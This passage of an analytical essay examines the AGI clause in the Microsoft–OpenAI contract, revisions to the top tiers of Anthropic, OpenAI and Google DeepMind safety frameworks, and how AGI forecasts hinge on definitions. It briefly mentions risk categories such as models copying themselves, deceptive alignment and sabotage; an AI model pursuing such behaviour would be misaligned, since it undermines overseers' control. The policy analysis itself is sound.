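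Willison asks whether AGI had therefore come to mean whatever earns $100 billion. The words "only when" suggest the narrower reading that OpenAI could not declare AGI without meeting the profit condition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* likewise describes the condition as an addition to the older definition. The condition makes sense as protection for investors, because OpenAI's systems would have to be capable of earning everything Microsoft was due before OpenAI could cut Microsoft off.

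Profit is a poor sign of capability, though it is attractive as a criterion because accountants can measure it, unlike general intelligence. Apple has made about $100 billion in a single year, largely by selling phones. A company with a real AGI might make very little if competition from rivals with AGI pushed prices down, or if it spent its income on more computing power. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The condition could therefore have delayed a declaration of AGI for years, whatever OpenAI's models could do.

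The criterion was also harder to measure than it looks. It referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would have had to predict how much a system could earn, and OpenAI would have benefited from an optimistic prediction.

The threshold may also have been rising. According to court filings examined by the technology news site GeekWire, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, remarked in 2019 that OpenAI's limit on investors' returns was "larger than 90% of public companies". A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion. GeekWire reported that a footnote to the memo included an annual increase of 20% from 2025, which would double the figure in about four years. If the AGI criterion was tied to the same maximum return, it would have become harder to meet each year under the same contract wording.

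### Why the two companies wanted different dates

OpenAI had an interest in declaring AGI early, which conflicted with Microsoft's interest in a late declaration. After declaring AGI, OpenAI could have kept its best models to itself or offered them to Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft needed continued access to justify its spending. Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that this spending exceeded $100 billion, including data centres and hosting, according to GeekWire.

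How much Microsoft stood to lose is uncertain. According to GeekWire's account of the court filings, an AGI declaration by OpenAI's board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. But a source told The Information, as The Decoder relays, that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If the source was right, an early declaration would have done Microsoft much less harm. Even so, Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would pick a high-performing model and declare AGI prematurely (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*).

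The two companies' opinions about AGI matched their interests. According to the news site OODA Loop, Sam Altman and other OpenAI executives believed during the renegotiation that they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Both sides may have been sincere, since people who build AI tend to expect more of it than people who buy it. But the definition was so loose that neither side could have shown the other to be wrong.

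OpenAI never declared that it had reached AGI, although for six years it was the sole judge and had a financial reason to do so. The simplest explanation is that none of its systems came close to meeting the definition. The profit condition would have been another obstacle. The 2019 agreement also required Microsoft's approval for any change to OpenAI's corporate structure. By 2025 OpenAI badly wanted to become a more conventional company, and a financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the change. Declaring AGI against Microsoft's wishes could have put that approval at risk, which may have discouraged OpenAI from doing it.

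### An expert panel without a published definition

On 28 October 2025 the companies settled both matters. Microsoft accepted the restructuring and received a stake of about 27% in the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. Under the new AGI terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI would still decide when to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration.

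Microsoft's rights now ended at different times:

- **Models and products:** through 2032, including models developed after AGI.
- **Research methods:** until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- **A share of OpenAI's revenue:** until the panel verified AGI, with no final date.
- **Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to offering its models through Microsoft's cloud:** until AGI.

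Microsoft would keep the models either way, so reaching AGI mattered less than before. Microsoft's new stake in OpenAI also slightly reduced the conflict between the companies. If verification had saved OpenAI a dollar in revenue-share payments, Microsoft would have lost that dollar but owned about a quarter of the company that kept it. OpenAI still had the stronger reason to want AGI verified early.

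The panel addressed one fault in the old arrangement, which let a party to the contract judge its own case, but it left the definition of AGI unsettled. Independent experts would still have had to choose the tasks, decide what "most" means and pick the people for comparison, and experts disagree about AGI as much as other people do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig thought in 2023 that it had already arrived, while Gary Marcus doubted in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra qualified. Whoever appointed the panel could have predicted its verdict fairly well from the members' published views. In commercial arbitration, each side often names one arbitrator and those two agree on a third, so with a panel like that, the dispute over what AGI means would have shifted to who the third member should be.

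Outside judges work better when the parties agree on a test first. A surveyor can certify that a building meets its specification because someone has already written one. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had announced neither the panel's members nor its criteria, and that Altman and Nadella had made clear on a joint podcast that they did not share a definition of AGI. There is no public sign that the companies appointed anyone to the panel in the six months before its role disappeared.

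In his 2024 complaint, Musk asked a court to rule on whether GPT-4, GPT-4o and other OpenAI models were AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence, according to *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (legalpdf, 2024). But at the 2026 trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that this was not "a technical case" and limited it to whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The Information reported on the day of the closing arguments that AGI had come up constantly but hardly anyone had discussed it directly.

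### From an unchanged definition to no definition

In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, which Willison quotes, the companies said they had not changed the contract's definition of AGI or the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it. The public had still not seen the definition, so outsiders could not tell what standard OpenAI had to meet.

The statement came out on the day Amazon announced an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon was to pay $15 billion by the end of March, and it could have to invest the other $35 billion within five business days of an undisclosed milestone being met. Some journalists guessed that the milestone was AGI. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire took as a sign that they had guessed wrong. Taken literally, though, Altman ruled out only deals that end when AGI is reached, so the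 milestone that triggers Amazon's payment could still be AGI.

Two months later, on 27 April, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the remaining AGI conditions with dates. OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a limit on the total. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. GeekWire, citing The Information, reported that the limit on payments is $38 billion. Under the October terms, OpenAI could have avoided at least some of those payments if a panel had verified AGI early.

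Hayden Field observed in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* that, with the panel gone, OpenAI may never have to announce that it has reached AGI. OpenAI lost the chance to end the payments early, and Microsoft lost its exclusive position. In return, they got terms tied to the year 2030, which need no panel to verify and which neither could dispute by redefining AGI.

Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* had called a contractual dispute over AGI "almost inevitable", given the opaque terms and the sums involved. The companies did quarrel over where AGI begins and who decides, but they renegotiated before anyone had to rule on a declaration. An upper limit on the tier would have made no difference, because they weren't disputing how far a system might go beyond AGI. A vague entry condition and a judge with a stake in the outcome were enough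 to cause the trouble. The October agreement fixed the problem with the judge but left the entry condition vague.

### Whether the public claim became cheaper

Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September 2026. According to the blog Tech Trenches, this was 129 days after the companies amended the contract, and at the same briefing he said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

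Dropping the clause probably made such remarks less risky for OpenAI, although no known document shows that the company had been holding back. While the clause was in force, Microsoft could have taken a statement like Brockman's as the first step towards ending its rights. A panel would also have asked for evidence about economically valuable work, such as the GDPval score missing from Astra's launch materials. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* found the omission odd, but by September leaving out the score had no contractual consequences. Siegler thought that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI therefore had nothing to lose by using it.

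The timing fits other explanations too. Astra was a much stronger model than its predecessors, and Brockman may simply have found it impressive. Jensen Huang had been announcing AGI since March, with no such contract to worry about. The clause had made casual talk of AGI risky for OpenAI while offering a reward for a successful formal declaration, and removing it ended both the risk and the reward. Brockman talked freely about AGI but declined to declare it, as one would expect after such a change. But this is one launch by one company, and he might have said the same thing under the old contract.

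### The charter's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's charter contains a second trigger based on AGI, but this one gives OpenAI the opposite incentive. The company promised in 2018 that if a like-minded, safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Typically, the project would need a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

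OpenAI had a reason to read the definition of AGI loosely in the contract, but it has a reason to read nearly the same words strictly in its charter, because admitting that a rival is close to AGI would mean it had to stop competing. A company could do both without openly contradicting itself if it measured work by wages in one case and by hours in the other.

It would be harder to show that a rival had met the charter's condition than to show that it had built AGI, because the condition is a forecast about another company's unfinished work, much of which OpenAI cannot see. Suppose OpenAI gave a rival a 40% chance of succeeding within two years, and an outside forecaster gave it 60%. Even if the rival succeeded in that time, its success would not prove OpenAI's estimate wrong, because events with a 40% chance often happen. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the rival shared its values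 and cared enough about safety, and it could refuse on either ground.

The promise is still in the charter, whose text Willison found unchanged since at least March 2019. Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract repeatedly over the same period. The charter's stability is probably weak evidence that it is well worded. Microsoft had lawyers, money at stake and a veto over OpenAI's restructuring, so it could press for better terms. The charter's promise would benefit a hypothetical competitor that has signed nothing and may not want the help, and no outside body decides when the promise applies.

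The promise covers a project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. If OpenAI has already reached AGI with Astra, as Brockman believes, no rival can meet that condition and the promise has lapsed. If it has not, a rival could still meet the condition, and several scored about as well as Astra on ARC-AGI-3 within three months. OpenAI would then have to estimate how close each of them is to AGI, using a definition it could not settle with Microsoft in nearly seven years.

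## How AI companies define and revise the highest tiers of their safety frameworks

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company lists the abilities that would make its models dangerous and the safeguards it will apply once a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own that December. In May 2024 Google DeepMind became the third leading company to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

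As with AGI, the company that builds a model decides whether it has reached the top tier. But a company that places its model in a top safety tier may have to delay the model or pay for better security. If labels are unstable because the judges are self-interested, companies are likely to be slow to place models in these tiers and to loosen the rules as their models get close.

### The top tiers in late 2026

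Anthropic ties its heaviest obligations to the automation of research and development (R&D). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December, when Anthropic updated its policy page. OpenAI's top tier, "Critical", has a separate entry condition for each kind of risk. OpenAI published the cybersecurity condition in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Google DeepMind also sets separate "critical capability levels" for each kind of risk. The example below follows the September 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

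| Company and tier | Entry condition | What the company must do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated R&D | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Carry out planned security, record-keeping and alignment work; delay models only in certain competitive situations | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff |
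| OpenAI: Critical (cybersecurity) | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Apply safeguards during development as well as before release | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind: critical capability level (AI research) | A model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Apply security and deployment safeguards | The company's own governance bodies |

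None of these tiers has an upper limit.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, which specify the precautions a laboratory takes. Biosafety level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, and level 4 is for deadly ones with no good treatment. Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. The research centre GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

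The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. Anthropic promised to define the tests for each higher level by the time it had built models at the level below. This was a clever way to avoid an open-ended top tier, because every model would have a defined level above its own.

In Version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic restricted the term "ASL" to sets of safeguards. It had previously covered classes of models as well. Separate "capability thresholds" now described which abilities would require those safeguards. This was closer to the biosafety system ASLs were modeled on, in which biologists sort microbes into risk groups and set the laboratory's biosafety level separately. It also let Anthropic protect against one dangerous ability without treating the whole model as a higher class.

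Other changes in version 2.0 made the framework stricter in some ways and looser in others. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI development. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. But under the 2023 version, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own triggered stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 reduced this ability to a "checkpoint" that only prompted more testing. Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for ASL-3 protection.

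Anthropic also raised the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late and explained that the shorter interval had forced staff to hurry. It also disclosed that tests in one area had not been designed to provide the safety margin mentioned in the old policy, and the new version dropped the numerical margin. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, but in both cases it relaxed a requirement it had missed.

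In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's framework added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also split the threshold for AI research into two, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically speeding up progress. At the same time, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level in advance, because it had found that "Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

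The objection to a single ladder is a good one, because a model may be close to helping with biological weapons but far from automating research, and calling it "an ASL-4 model" or not would hide that difference. But the promise also guaranteed that there would always be a next tier with an entry condition, which a list of separate thresholds doesn't.

Anthropic published version 2.2 on 14 May 2025. ASL-3 security was already not required to stop theft by the most sophisticated insiders under a foreign state's control. The new version extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this tier came from many people getting around a model's restrictions, and that the few employees able to steal a model would add little to it. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards.

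### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the policy's central promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February 2026, no longer made this commitment unconditionally.

The policy now lists two sets of safeguards for each threshold: those Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. The industry safeguards are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For automated R&D, the industry list calls for a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own list has ambitious security research, comprehensive records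 of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and published reports on the results.

Anthropic now uses ASLs only as names for the safeguards on its existing models. For future models, it decided that a fixed list of controls was "overly rigid" and chose instead to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. So the company never defined the upper levels as it had planned in 2023, and replaced them with unnumbered thresholds that come with no promise of a next one.

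Anthropic must still delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated R&D threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Both require Anthropic to know what its competitors are doing, and it concedes that it often won't. It may also pause in other cases and writes that it would strongly consider doing so.

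The rewrite also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, keep a public list of safety goals and explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on competitors creating similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must both approve it. Version 3.2 then let the trust request outside reviews. Outsiders can now learn more about Anthropic's models, but the company has promised less about when it will stop.

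### What counts as doubling

Clarifying a threshold can change what it measures, as Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows. Version 3.0 of the company's safety framework referred to AI compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic found that readers could take this to mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Version 3.1, released in April 2026, specified the first meaning.

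In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold improvement. A year at double speed contains two normal years of progress, so it brings an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Researchers who got twice as much done might fall well short of that, because their experiments still have to wait for computers and some of the extra work will lead nowhere. The reading Anthropic chose is therefore the harder one to satisfy, so the safeguards take effect later.

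In July, version 3.4 excluded another case, in which AI tools only keep progress from slowing down. If progress would have fallen to half its old speed without the tools, then keeping it at the old speed doubles the pace compared with what would have happened. Anthropic does not count this doubling, because progress may simply continue as before instead of accelerating. The exclusion makes sense because the threshold is supposed to catch the start of a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Anthropic also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and its two revisions of the definition in five months support that.

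### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework graded each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if its remaining risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that risk was high or lower.

In April 2025, OpenAI kept the names of its top two capability levels, High and Critical, and dropped the lower levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open "unprecedented new pathways" to it. Before OpenAI releases a model with a High capability, the revised *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks. A model with a Critical capability also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

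Dropping the two lower levels mostly tidied the framework, since OpenAI wanted each remaining level to correspond to a definite duty. Other changes mattered more. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The rival clause clearly loosened the policy. The change for high-risk models is harder to judge, because the old rule also allowed the release of a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards reduced the remaining risk to medium. OpenAI replaced that named level with the word "sufficiently", which gives critics a less specific standard to hold it to.

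OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework and planned to address it through rules for users, such as limits on political campaigning. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its critical capability levels. The two companies had access to much the same research, so their opposite choices suggest that the list of risks in a framework depends a good deal on judgement, or on what the company finds convenient.

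The framework set a condition for entering the Critical tier, but nobody yet knew in detail what to do with a model that met it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that OpenAI seemed to expect ordinary layers of protection to be enough at High and probably at Critical. In a separate document from May 2026 explaining how its practices fit new laws, OpenAI (2026) kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

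### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind has always set its critical capability levels by domain rather than ranking whole models on one scale. Its 2024 framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, as summarised in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in an online archive of AI policies. Anthropic adopted a similar structure five months later, when it separated its capability thresholds from its AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

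Most of the later changes were additions. Version 2.0, released in February 2025, covered deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to cooperate while pursuing a different goal, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions in version 3.0 to identify the threats that needed the most rigorous treatment. In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) introduced a second kind of threshold in some areas, the "tracked capability level".

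The analysis of version 3.1 described the tracked levels and a higher security standard as improvements, but called a new section on governance thin. It found that the framework still relied on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". Dividing risks more finely does not help much with that problem, because a company with many well-defined thresholds may still be the only judge of them.

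### Placing models in a tier as a precaution

Companies have often applied a tier's safeguards to a model without establishing that the model belonged in that tier. When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, it had concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the relevant threshold for help with weapons, but it had not determined that the model had done so.

Under such a rule, safeguards apply unless someone rules out the dangerous ability. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has it. That is enough to require safeguards, whereas a rule that required proof of the ability would let the model be released without them. A vague entry condition then does less damage, because disagreement about whether a model qualifies is itself a reason for caution.

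Applying the label as a precaution also makes it less informative. "Critical" may mean that a model has demonstrated an ability or only that the developer couldn't rule it out. This is a kind of inflation, though it has a better purpose than a premature claim to AGI. A company can avoid the confusion by reporting which it means.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on tests over the previous few days and expert assessments. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at the High level. The company paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

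Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that many Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold. It had also paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that kind had not started. OpenAI was responding to both the Critical finding and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Astra had played no part in that incident, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the Critical finding. By the launch on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, OpenAI had placed the model in the Critical tier.

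In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what crossing the threshold would have required. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its broader conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research.

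### A threshold met in advance

By summer the question was whether AI had doubled the speed of progress. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to an unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. With Anthropic's illustrative ninefold baseline, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year and the threshold factor of 2 would mean an 81-fold improvement, a difference too small for any measurement of AI progress to detect.

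The verdicts therefore differed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the models had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the public evidence that the models had crossed the threshold.

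Outsiders could not settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. This may well be true, and it means the public is likely to see less of the evidence for the top tier as that evidence gets better.

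Anthropic announced its own assessment in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. On 2 November 2026 it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it reported that it had met it, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, which may have encouraged the company to be more explicit there than its policy required.

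One day before the second filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that the company observes *or expects*. Waiting for proof would have been risky because measurements of faster progress lag behind the research that caused it, and Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had missed an acceleration before.

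Anthropic's duties to delay apply when it has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated R&D threshold. But the company can also cross that threshold through its expected rate of progress, and it is unclear from the policy which model, if any, would then be highly capable. Anthropic wrote in November that it was still evaluating the implications.

### What the dates show about motive

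The table sets the main revisions beside what was happening to the companies' models.

| Date and version | Main changes | Models around that time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | Tightened: new threshold for AI research. Loosened: testing every six months, self-copying only a checkpoint. Clarified: ASLs are safeguards | Latest tests finished three days late |
| February 2025, Google DeepMind 2.0 | Tightened: deceptive alignment added | |
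| March 2025, Anthropic 2.1 | Tightened: new threshold for state weapons programmes. Loosened: no promise to define the next level in advance | First ASL-3 model less than two months away |
| April 2025, OpenAI 2 | Loosened: rival clause, persuasion moved out. Clarified: two levels instead of four | Models approached High in biology by June |
| 14 May 2025, Anthropic 2.2 | Loosened: more insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Opus 4 released under ASL-3 on 22 May |
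| September 2025, Google DeepMind 3.0 | Tightened: harmful manipulation added. Clarified: sharper definitions | |
| 24 February 2026, Anthropic 3.0 | Loosened: pause commitment became conditional, upper ASLs abandoned. Tightened: regular risk reports | On 10 February, Anthropic found a research threshold hard to rule out for Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026, Anthropic 3.1 | Clarified: doubling refers to progress, not productivity | |
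| April 2026, Google DeepMind 3.1 | Tightened: tracked levels, higher security standard | |
| April and May 2026, Anthropic 3.2 and 3.3 | Tightened: trust can request outside review. Clarified: threshold for novel weapons reworded | |
| 8 July 2026, Anthropic 3.4 | Clarified: offsetting a slowdown does not count. Loosened: fewer staff see unredacted reports | METR thought the threshold might have been crossed by 15 July |

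Companies tended to relax a duty shortly before it would have applied. Eight days before Anthropic first had to protect a model from theft, it narrowed the list of thieves those protections had to stop. It dropped its unconditional commitment to pause two weeks after admitting that it was getting hard to rule out that a model had reached a threshold. The duties that companies added more often concerned reporting or more distant dangers.

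The charitable reading is that nobody in 2023 could have known which safeguards the models of 2026 would need. People who write rules for systems that don't exist yet will get many of them wrong and usually discover the mistakes when they first try to apply the rules. Cautious drafters would also tend to make early rules too strict, so honest corrections should loosen them more often than not. Anthropic's removal of the self-copying trigger is a plausible example, since the company explained why that ability was less dangerous than it had feared.

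Both readings therefore predict revisions just before a rule takes effect, so the dates of the revisions can't show which reading is right. Closeness to a launch is especially weak evidence, because if a company releases a model every two months, any day of the year is within a month of a release. The dates do make ignorance a poor excuse in some cases, since Anthropic almost certainly knew what Opus 4 could do eight days before releasing it. They don't show when staff began drafting a change or whether staff would have made it for a weaker model, but dated internal drafts and test results could.

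Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for the most important change, version 3.0's withdrawal of the old commitment. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen". By its own account, then, Anthropic withdrew the commitment before a competitor's behaviour had tested it, and for a reason that was foreseeable in 2023. OpenAI's rival clause rests on the same argument. The argument may be right, but it means that the duties in a top tier now depend partly on what the least cautious competitor does.

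In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each acknowledged that they had, or might have, reached a top tier, although simple self-interest would predict denial. OpenAI volunteered that Astra might be Critical and accepted some delay. Anthropic decided that it had met its research threshold even though most of the experts who had looked at the July data leaned against that conclusion, and three weeks later it had not rewritten the policy to escape the result. But both findings came after the companies had reduced what reaching those tiers committed them to, which made it easier to be candid. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, Astra could have been released only if safeguards had brought the risk down to medium, and under Anthropic's, missing safeguards would have meant a pause.

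Most of these revisions concerned entry conditions and duties and had little to do with the top tier's lack of an upper limit. The missing limit may matter more from now on, because OpenAI has no tier above Critical. A later model with far stronger cyber abilities than Astra's would get the same rating and, under the present rules, the same general instruction to minimise the risks. In August OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and promised to revise the framework to reflect future models' capabilities.

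## How forecasts change with the definition of AGI and superintelligence

AGI forecasters can't drop the term "AGI" the way Microsoft and OpenAI could delete it from their contract when it became inconvenient. AGI is the event the forecasters are predicting, and somebody eventually has to decide whether it has happened.

### What a forecast needs from a definition

To check a forecast, people need an event that independent judges would date alike. Without one, nobody can score even a very precise prediction.

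Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ana gives a 70% chance that superintelligence will exist by the end of 2027, and Ben gives 30%. If a judge rules that it exists, Ana scores 0.09 and Ben 0.49, and if the judge rules that it doesn't, the scores swap.

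Suppose the best system of 2027 outperforms every individual human but not a large organisation of experts. It is a superintelligence by Google DeepMind's 2023 definition, but not by the one Genewein and colleagues adopted in 2026. Neither Ana nor Ben said which definition they meant, so studying the system could not show which of them was the better forecaster. An upper limit on superintelligence would not help, because they only need to know when a system enters the tier.

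Forecasts of a specific achievement are easier to score than forecasts of AGI, because nobody has to define intelligence first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came the following year, which gives the first group a Brier score of 0.04 and the second 0.49, where lower is better. This result counts in the first group's favour, but one result doesn't show that they forecast better in general.

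### Every task or every occupation

The estimate TIME reported, a 10% chance that AI would outperform humans by 2027, came from a survey that also shows how much forecasts depend on the wording of the question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked about human-level AI in two ways.

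| Event | Definition | People who answered | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | For any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

Both definitions covered what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and excluded work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. The forecast date for machines that can do every occupation was still 69 years later than the date for machines that can do every task. This gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

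Grace and colleagues do not know why the two questions drew different answers, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the first question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the second, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may also have imagined machines actually replacing workers, even though they were told to ignore adoption.

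The format of the question also changed the forecasts. Half the participants named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second. Both groups had the same definition, so better definitions would not remove every such difference.

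Sarma and colleagues think forecasters also disagree because they have different stages in mind. An ability may first exist inside one company, then spread to ordinary products, and only later change the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. After American factories first adopted electricity, its full effect on productivity took two to four decades to appear, although software can spread much faster than electric motors.

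The survey's dates are now mainly of historical interest. The same researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems, and AI did so in about three.

A more recent survey uses a more detailed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting current events. In April and May 2026, the institute asked them about a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

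- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance that the median date implies gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rather than an even chance.

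The shift from 2047 to 2050 between the two surveys is very weak evidence that experts have become slightly more pessimistic, because the surveys questioned different people in different ways. The 2026 definition is also easier to meet in most respects, since it leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost more than a person. Over the previous nine months, the panel's experts had raised their expectations of AI's effect on society.

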